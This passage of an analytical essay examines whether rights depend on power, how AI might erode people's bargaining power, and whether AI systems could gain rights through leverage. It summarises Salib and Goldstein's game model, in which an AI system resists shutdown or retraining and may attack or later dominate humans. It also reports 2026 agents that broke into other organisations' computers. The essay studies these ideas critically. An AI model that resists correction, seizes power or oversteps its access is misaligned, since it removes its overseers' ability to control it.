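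On this account, power and moral progress work together. The debunker assumes that if serfs gained their freedom by making trouble, the justice of their claim was irrelevant. Railton would say that they made trouble because the arrangement neglected their interests, and that this neglect was the injustice. A belief in serfs' rights that grew out of their pressure then has a suitable connection to the truth. (This doesn't bring back the view that Rousseau attacked, because the serfs would have been wronged even if they had never been able to resist.)

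Railton also thinks we have grounds to question a moral intuition, however firmly we hold it, if mechanisms that push towards socially rational outcomes play no significant role in explaining it. A planter's belief that slaves were content easily fails this test. Railton expects dominant moral views to be especially unreliable where large conflicts of interest coincide with large differences in power.

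A defense of equal rights based on this account relies on Railton's definition of what is right, which history can't confirm. Railton acknowledges that his explanations are too general to distinguish his theory from close rivals, such as one that gives extra weight to a fair distribution. Someone who thinks the widow keeps her right to the field even when everyone else would gain more from taking it will reject the definition, and evidence about peasant revolts can't prove them wrong.

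The other difficulty is that privileged people feel discontent too, and they can usually do more about it. Railton accepts that pressure may exclude some interests while including others, and he claims no steady trend towards justice. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World began late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years. He claims at most an uneven, long-run tendency to include the interests of groups that can mobilise to some degree, and only in favourable circumstances.

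This mechanism doesn't help people who can't make their discontent felt, and their silence is no evidence that others treat them justly. In a footnote, Railton names children and future generations as groups that cannot mobilise effectively. He thinks pressure on their behalf comes from people who have come to include others' interests among their own, as a person does with the interests of his future self, but he says little about how this happens. His theory badly needs that explanation. Without it, his own test would count against the belief that a severely disabled child has rights, since the child never put pressure on anyone. Future generations are in an even worse position, because the child at least has parents now, while the people who make a decision today will be dead by the time future generations can complain about it.

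## Human rights if states need people less

Railton's mechanism works only for people who can make trouble when others neglect them. Most adults can, because governments and employers depend on their work, their taxes and sometimes their willingness to fight. Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence, and that many rights would then decay. Ordinary adults would be in much the same position as a severely disabled child, whom others protect only if they want to.

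The argument has three premises. Governments conceded rights partly because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. AI systems and robots could replace people in all three roles. And institutions decay when the people they protect cannot defend them. History supports the first premise much better for some rights, such as votes for conscripts in wartime, than for others, such as votes for Swiss women. The second is a forecast. The third gets the least attention, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it. (The argument concerns legal and effective rights. On a status-based view, people would keep their moral rights however little anyone needed them.)

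### How the versions differ

An early version, from 2021, extends Acemoglu and Robinson's work on why elites accept democracy. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because a car plant is harder to divide up than an estate and because the factory owners gained from the schools that voters wanted. They also had more to fear from refusing the vote, since their workers lived close together in cities and mass armies had armed many of those workers. Full automation would reverse both changes. A strike would not hurt the owners, and a population living on welfare payments would have strong reason to tax them heavily.

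Another piece of evidence for this version is that democracies have been common for only about two hundred of the roughly five thousand years that states have existed. This is weak evidence about the future because most people in the earlier states were illiterate farmers. The economic reasoning is stronger, but it goes beyond Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The model explains why an elite that faces no threat would never share power, but it doesn't explain why such an elite would end an existing democracy.

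*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people could lose rights without anyone wanting to take them away. Firms and governments hand work to AI systems because their competitors do, and those that refuse fall behind. People now influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and also without trying, because a company has to pay its workers and a government needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

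In the milder scenario, people may remain comfortable and keep voting, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is, and elections change little. People keep the legal right to vote, but it gives them less influence over government. In the harsher scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on the incentives of the people in charge. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they get a return on the investment and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose the first reason, much as some oil states have. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and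 ministries, and oil runs out. If Smith and Waldner are right that oil does not generally prevent democracy, the comparison is less worrying than it looks.

Two oil states show how much the second reason can matter. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who report that deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that fear of revolt would help people under advanced AI, because better surveillance and armed drones could remove it.

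A 2026 essay, *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, proposes that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold vital work. The economic versions tend to neglect the need to coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, scattered and illiterate. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state listened to the calls. If this is right, surveillance could take away people's power even while employers still needed them.

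Another argument from 2026 is that robots may carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that governments may be able to ignore mass protests once they no longer need the protesters' goodwill to produce weapons. Hariri and Wingender found that well-armed autocracies were less likely to become democracies, which gives this argument some support. It also depends less than the other versions on how many people have jobs.

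### Jobs in 2026

Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that most firms would first respond to capable AI by hiring fewer junior staff, not by dismissing anyone. American payroll records now show something similar. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied the occupations whose tasks AI is most able to do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in these occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in others. Young people's employment in these occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

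Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and the losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide loss of jobs, no comparable gap for experienced workers and little effect on base pay so far. They also warn that the data do not establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before most people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

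Other evidence suggests that AI is not the cause. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), by the public broadcaster OPB, the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and that he suspects remote work. The same report cites a New York Fed analysis that found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* observes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for exposure to remote work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

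These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital adds to the gap between occupations but not to unemployment. AI has probably reduced hiring in some junior jobs, though nobody can yet say by how much. Employers are still far from being able to do without workers in general.

Employment is an imperfect measure of bargaining power. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that people could all have jobs and still be powerless. It considers the economist Alex Imas's suggestion that work will move to occupations where customers want a human, such as nursing, teaching, live performance and craft brewing, and points out that nothing would happen if every podcaster went on strike.

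The example works for podcasters but not for nurses or childcare workers. When Icelandic women stopped work, including childcare, for a day in 1975, hardly anyone could ignore it. A better form of the objection is that such a strike mostly hurts other citizens, and a ruler whose power stations, ministries and police ran without people might tolerate a lot of public inconvenience.

Tax revenue may be a better indicator. In 2022, taxes on company profits provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say their prediction is coming true if rich countries' revenue starts to look like an oil state's. This test is useful because it measures a government's dependence on people before anyone has lost a right. Judging by the 2022 figures, most rich governments still depended heavily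 on workers.

### Soldiers and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence on whether machines can replace soldiers, and so far they have not. By 2025, drones were causing most of the casualties, by most estimates. But both sides still needed infantry to hold trenches and towns, and people to fly, repair and supply the drones. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of men. The tank has probably lost more value than any other weapon, because a drone costing a few hundred dollars can destroy one. Orwell argued that cheap, simple weapons give ordinary people more power against the state, and by that test a cheap drone is closer to a rifle than to a bomber.

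Even a government that needs soldiers may not have to give them rights. Russia called up 300,000 men in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. The government has since recruited mainly by offering large payments. The historian Harold James noted in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Vladimir Putin relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from outlying regions because he knew that residents of Moscow and St Petersburg were unsuited to the war. The state took its soldiers from people who were in a poor position to demand anything except money.

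James argued that mass armies had made politics more democratic and that automated war was moving power away from the people again. Evidence from the front shows at most the beginning of this change. But controlling a country's own citizens is easier than fighting an army. A crowd does not have artillery or jamming equipment, and a government that identifies the organisers in advance may prevent a crowd from forming.

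Kulveit and colleagues explain how human police and soldiers limit a government. It can't treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as when East German security forces held their fire in Leipzig in 1989. A government could escape both limits while it still needed infantry on its borders. We can therefore learn little from the fighting in Ukraine about the kind of automation that would most weaken political rights.

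### Whether rights outlast their causes

Even if governments granted many rights because they needed people, those rights could outlast the need, just as a fire can keep burning after the match that lit it goes out. The argument from AI relies on the assumption that rights last only as long as the need does.

The end of conscription partly tests the argument that people have rights because states need them. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and most of western Europe followed after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from men it no longer expected to fight. Retired people also keep their rights, although they neither fight nor work for wages, and rich countries spend a great deal on their pensions and health care. Defenders of the argument can answer that these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and that workers expect to grow old themselves.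 That is a fair answer, but it means we can't learn from any past case what happens when a government stops needing people in every role at once.

Some groups did lose rights when the power protecting them disappeared, as the freed people of Guadeloupe did in 1802. Southern states took away most of the value of Black men's votes after federal troops stopped defending those voters in the 1870s. White landowners still needed Black workers to grow cotton, but this gave the landowners a reason to control the workers and did not protect the workers' votes.

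Automation might therefore make some rights safer. Nobody gains much by enslaving people whose work is worth nothing, and Domar's account of serfdom suggests that lords let peasants go when free labour was cheap. The rights most at risk would be those that require the powerful to give something up, such as welfare payments, control over taxation and a share of scarce land. If there were no jobs, the freedom to leave one would do little to make up for losing these rights.

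Laws and habits can also protect people after the original reason for them has gone. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. When Norway found oil, it had an honest civil service and had been a stable democracy for more than half a century. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse, though they think few countries are as well governed as Norway.

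### Whether the powerful would still need consent

Critics of the weapons version reply that robots can win a battle but can't make a hostile population cooperate. The American army defeated Iraq's in a few weeks in 2003, then fought insurgents for years. People who regard a government as illegitimate can hide its enemies and sabotage its pipelines. The critics argue that the government can stop them only if it wins their acceptance or is willing to kill or expel them in large numbers.

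This reply works well if a ruler wants what a population produces. It is much weaker if he wants only a mine and has machines to dig it, guard it and carry away the ore. Settlers in California had little use for the labour of most Native Californians and killed thousands of them. People might still be able to sabotage power lines or data centres, but the ruler, like the landowner in the bargaining example, would have a reason to fence them out.

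Property might protect people who can't threaten anyone. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could easily take it by force. *The case for AI property rights* (last revised January 2026) argues that they leave it alone mainly because seizing it would make every other owner fear being next. People would stop investing, and the states that seized the wealth would have less to buy. If this is right, people whose labour is worthless could still live safely on what they own, because all other owners rely on the same rules.

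British slave owners benefited from this kind of reasoning when Parliament compensated them in 1833. But owners do not always see the seizure of other people's property as a threat to their own. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540, took their land and sold much of it to gentlemen. These gentlemen's own estates remained secure, and they could see that the seizures were aimed at religious houses rather than at landowners like them.

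The essay acknowledges that the protection could fail if one AI system overtook everyone else, if AI systems became much better at coordinating than people are, or if "AIs against humans" became the obvious way to divide the world. It cites the colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the takers. According to the essay, gradual mixing of people and AI systems would probably be safer than a sudden meeting between two separate societies.

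Secure property also does not help people who have none. The poorer half of American households own only a few per cent of the country's wealth, and they would need another source of income if wages disappeared.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out conflict. They include feedback that weakens people but none that leads them to resist, so in these accounts society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as bank customers withdraw their money when they expect the bank to fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore produce mass movements and new laws before the technology arrives.

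This correction is important because people would be resisting while they still had votes and jobs. It also fits Railton's observation that groups often protest threats to entitlements they already have. But resistance can fail, as the farm labourers' attacks on threshing machines did in the Swing riots. The trade unionists who campaigned against the Master and Servant law did much better, and many of them, unlike the labourers, could vote.

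### Ways to keep some bargaining power

If rights depend on votes and organisation, people would do best to secure other protections before their labour loses its value. One possibility is broad ownership. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 for each person in the country, and spending 3 per cent of it a year would provide about $9,000 each. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could support people in the same way.

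The security of such a fund depends on who controls it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Shares held in residents' own names would have been harder to take away, but residents could also have sold them in a bad year. Either way, ownership gives people an income that governments can tax and owners can spend on politics, but it does not make anyone need their work.

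Drago and Laine also want developers to focus on AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually to give everyone control of AI systems that act for them. This would preserve some of people's economic power as long as a person working with an AI system outperformed the system alone. After that, competition would push firms to drop the person, as Drago and Laine expect in their default forecast.

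Limits on automated policing would address the danger that surveillance removes people's ability to organise. A legislature could require a human officer to approve every arrest and use of force, and could forbid the police to combine phone, camera and bank records without a warrant. A government planning to suppress protests would then still need the cooperation of many officers. Courts would still have to supervise those officers, because human discretion isn't always a protection. Sheriffs in the American South used theirs to keep Black people from voting. A government that feared a rival with automated forces would also be tempted to exempt its own army, the force it would need for a coup.

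## Whether AI systems could gain rights through power

The AI systems that might weaken people's bargaining power could gain bargaining power of their own. Some writers argue that people should then grant them legal rights, much as governments granted rights to workers and soldiers they could not safely ignore. The argument requires the systems to have goals, in the sense that they reliably plan and act to bring something about, but it does not require them to be conscious.

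The main views of rights disagree sharply about AI, as two hypothetical systems show. One controls a country's electricity grid and could black out every city, but feels nothing. The other is a small program on a laptop that can't affect anyone outside the room but suffers when its user torments it. On the grounding claim, the grid controller has rights because it is strong enough to insist on them, and the laptop program has none. A status-based view that starts from sentience gives the opposite answer. Views that start from agency, such as Gewirth's, are harder to apply, because an unfeeling system that pursues its own purposes might count as an agent.

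On the bargaining view, the grid controller would get terms from people only if it had goals they could help or hinder, could keep an agreement, and could withhold its work or do damage if they refused. A controller that merely malfunctions is dangerous, but nobody can make a deal with it. If a system came to need nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them, people would depend on its kindness, like the weak creatures Hume described.

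A skilled AI system may also have less bargaining power than a skilled worker. A company could rewrite the system's goals or replace it with copies of a more willing one, which a mine owner could not do with a striking miner. Suppose a system's work is worth $100 a day to a company, and a competitor's system would give the company $95. If the company and the system split the $5 difference equally, the system gets only $2.50. Critics of the idea of AI wages add that copying is so cheap that competition would push pay down to the cost of running the system. A system would have more leverage if all its copies refused to work at the same time, which might be easier for copies with identical goals than it was for miners.

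### Rights for the sake of peace

The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026). It focuses on AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate how people will react, and are moderately powerful. People can't reliably control such a system, but it can't be sure of defeating them either.

Current law treats an AI system as its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of his goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the courts and the police will support him. The system cannot achieve its goals if he replaces it, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game, with payoffs chosen for illustration:

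| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the system doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

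In one version of the game, giving an AI system a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed leads it to obey while humans exploit it, with payoffs of 1,500 for the system and 3,500 for humans. But this result is fragile. If attacking an unprepared opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that total could give the system more than the 1,000 it gets by fighting and still leave humans more than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. The system would also doubt humans' promise to respect the right, because keeping it would leave them with less and they would have a reason to break it before the system grew stronger.

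In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor distrust a promise of transfers for much the same reason. The solution in that model is the vote, but Salib and Goldstein rely on trade. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but nobody could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, because there might be no court left after a breach.

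In the model, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace then becomes each side's best choice if it expects the other not to attack. But a side that expects an attack should still attack first, so contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

The model makes peace look more secure than it would be. It gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded, but a real attacker would presumably keep its earlier profits. It would then be choosing between 5,000 and the value of the remaining trade, so a surprise attack would be worth more with fewer than 1,667 rounds left. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which lowers the value of distant or uncertain gains. They say that including it would generally just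 require more rounds, but this is true only if the discounting is very slight. If trade has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round for some unrelated reason, all future trade is worth only 300 on average, however many rounds are added. For it to be worth more than 5,000, the chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent.

The proposal depends on AI systems wanting to trade with people for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if the systems become better than people at everything. They compare such a system to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself. An AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, which people do need, Salib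 and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Even if a wage benefits both sides, it can still be too low to live on.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence offers some support, but neither side in these cases could expect to do without the other's labour permanently. Britain and Germany also went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers.

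Salib and Goldstein do not expect incentives to produce these rights automatically. Judges will keep treating AI systems as property until legislators change the law. Salib and Goldstein recommend changing it early, while the systems are still weak, because a concession people could have refused would show that they meant to cooperate. Governments have seldom conceded rights so early. The Swedish Conservatives, for example, resisted equal votes until revolution broke out in Germany.

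### Property and legal freedom

*The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems that owned property would have a reason not to seize other people's, even if they didn't want human labour. In the essay's view, other states don't seize Alaska's wealth because they fear being next, and AI systems with property would share that fear. Similarly, a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't have to worry that Amazon will take his cart, even though Amazon is far better organised than he is. Denying AI systems rights would remove this reason for restraint and give them a common grievance against people. As a warning, the essay cites Haiti, where Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

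Runaway self-improvement could defeat the argument by letting a single system overtake everyone else. The essay puts the chance of this at 5 to 10 per cent, a personal estimate based on noisy data. Another problem is that people sometimes destroy useful arrangements out of prejudice. The United States expelled the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, although they had treaties and had taken up the farming that earlier governments had urged on them. The consequences did not deter the Americans responsible. According to the essay, the expulsion made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars.

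Property rights might also make AI systems safer by changing what companies build. If a system owned its wages, its maker could recover the cost of training only if the system chose to hand them over, so companies would have a stronger commercial reason to give systems goals that people share. But training a system to give away its wages would weaken its right to them, because its consent would fail Bernard Williams's test.

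Some advocates want to give AI systems broader legal freedoms, under laws like those that apply to people. They argue that a system with legal ways to pursue its goals has less reason to deceive its makers or escape. Even a system that only wanted paperclips could earn money to buy them, and stealing them would put its supply at risk.

Critics reply that a system will consider breaking the law whenever it expects to gain, whatever the law allows. A system that can't fall ill might benefit from secretly starting a pandemic, whether or not it could own property. Advocates answer that people have conflicting aims too, and mostly live in peace because they don't gain from crime. That is partly true, but most people also want the approval of those around them and would feel ashamed to poison a neighbour even if nobody found out. Unless AI systems have similar motives, the law would have to rely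 much more on detection and punishment than it does with people.

### Whether rights would help an AI system to dominate

A more serious objection is that these rights could help a moderately powerful system become dominant. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, and keep its agreements until it no longer needed them. People might have been able to defeat it at the start, but by the time it attacked they could no longer do so.

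Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. Their main reply is that a moderately powerful system without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. Suppose they are right, and people would lose that early conflict half the time. If rights left a one-in-five chance that the system became dominant and then attacked, they would reduce the risk of defeat from 50 to 20 per cent. But if safeguards had already cut the chance of an early conflict to one in ten, the risk of defeat would be only 5 per cent without rights, and rights would raise it to 20 per cent. The reply therefore depends on how well people can control such systems without a bargain, and Salib and Goldstein assume in their model that people can't.

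The proposal also attaches duties to the rights. An AI system could improve its own abilities only under human oversight, and it could not buy weapons or political influence. It would have no right to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the system to escape control, since a breach might do no immediate harm. These duties are sensible, but enforcing them would require regulators to detect a system secretly improving itself, and if regulators can do that, people already have a good deal of control over the system.

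Salib and Goldstein also suggest preserving people's ability to harm AI systems in a conflict. Even an off-switch that only sometimes worked would make attacking people risky, and so would a device that crippled the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both can do better by agreeing to a peaceful split. If the AI system's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it would expect 76 per cent from fighting and people only 4. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but it could leave people with little more than 4 per cent. Haiti similarly avoided war when French warships arrived in 1825, but on unfair terms.

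### Welfare and human control

The laptop program that suffers gets nothing from any of these bargains, but an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long would cover it. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2025), they argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they suggest one in a thousand as the threshold. They also argue that some AI systems will pass this threshold by 2030. Denying this would require great confidence that consciousness depends on something machines will still lack, such as a living body, and the science does not justify that much confidence.

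Building on this argument, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and several colleagues, recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Giving a being some consideration doesn't commit anyone to giving it a vote or a bank account. The argument also doesn't depend on power, because how powerful a system is doesn't affect how likely it is to be able to suffer.

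Salib and Goldstein doubt that welfare is a workable basis for legal rights. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have many competing theories of how consciousness arises. Protecting AI welfare would also require people to make sacrifices for nothing in return, and their treatment of farm animals suggests that they rarely do this. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights might serve AI welfare better, because a capable system could decide for itself what is good for it.

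That may be right for capable systems, but it leaves out weak ones, much as theories of justice as reciprocity leave out people with severe disabilities. A sentient system that could not understand a contract would need a guardian and a law against cruelty. If its owner profited from tormenting it, it would probably get neither until someone else campaigned on its behalf.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes treating AI systems as persons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people design robots, own them and choose their goals, so people remain responsible for what robots do. She argues that treating a robot as a person diverts attention and resources from human beings and lets its makers avoid blame. She adds that people should not build robots that they would owe anything to. In a 2017 article with two legal scholars, she warns that a company could use an AI system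 with legal personality to shield itself from liability, since the system might own too little to pay for the damage it caused.

Bryson's argument is persuasive about products that companies design to seem needy. It is less helpful if a company unknowingly creates a system that can suffer, a possibility Sebo and Long think people should take seriously. Despite their different conclusions, both sides would prefer companies not to create such a system by accident.

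### What legislators and companies have done

American legislators have mostly acted to rule out legal rights for AI systems. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho excluded AI from legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April both houses of Tennessee's legislature passed one, by 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The same site's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it that month, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June. By September, AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted such bills in 12 states since 2022.

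Some of these bills go beyond legal status. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* and Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and *HB 1769* would also prevent anyone from marrying an AI system. A legislature can decide who has legal rights, but declaring a system nonsentient doesn't change whether it can suffer. Another Missouri bill, *HB 2286*, would deny personhood to AI, along with animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather.

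Supporters of the bills have a practical reason for them, which is that companies could use AI personhood to avoid responsibility. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports this concern among legislators and lawyers, and Bryson shares it. A state could address it by making companies liable for their systems, without deciding whether any future system could be conscious. AI Frontiers and The Regulatory Review both call the laws premature.

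Some protection has come from a company instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In August 2025 it let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every publicly released model as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Anthropic discussed these measures in Claude's constitution, its January 2026 description of how it wants the model to think and behave.

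These measures give Claude no legal right, and Anthropic could withdraw them. They are cheap, since storing a model costs far less than running it, so they provide little evidence of what a company would do if protecting a model were expensive. They resemble the gifts that Nietzsche thought people with power to spare might make, and they don't fit the causal claim, because no model forced Anthropic to adopt them.

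Users gave OpenAI's GPT-4o some protection. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The model stayed available while enough customers wanted it, but the bargaining power was theirs, and they could use it whether or not the model had any interest in continuing.

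In 2026, when AI agents took unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers, their developers responded with pauses and tighter safeguards, not concessions. This fits the more careful version of the power account, in which those in power make concessions only when repression would be worse for them than conceding, and when the other side can offer to stop. The developers could still shut the agents down or retrain them, and the agents had not offered to change their behaviour in exchange for anything. The response would be surprising if any group able to do harm could be expected to gain rights.

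The companies' response to these agents doesn't refute the power account, but it gives it little support, since almost any theory would predict that companies restrain dangerous products. A better test would be a system that people could not easily shut down, that asked for something specific, and that had a record of keeping its agreements. Until such a system exists, the agents look more like the Swing rioters, whose violence helped bring about a professional police force long before farm labourers got the vote.
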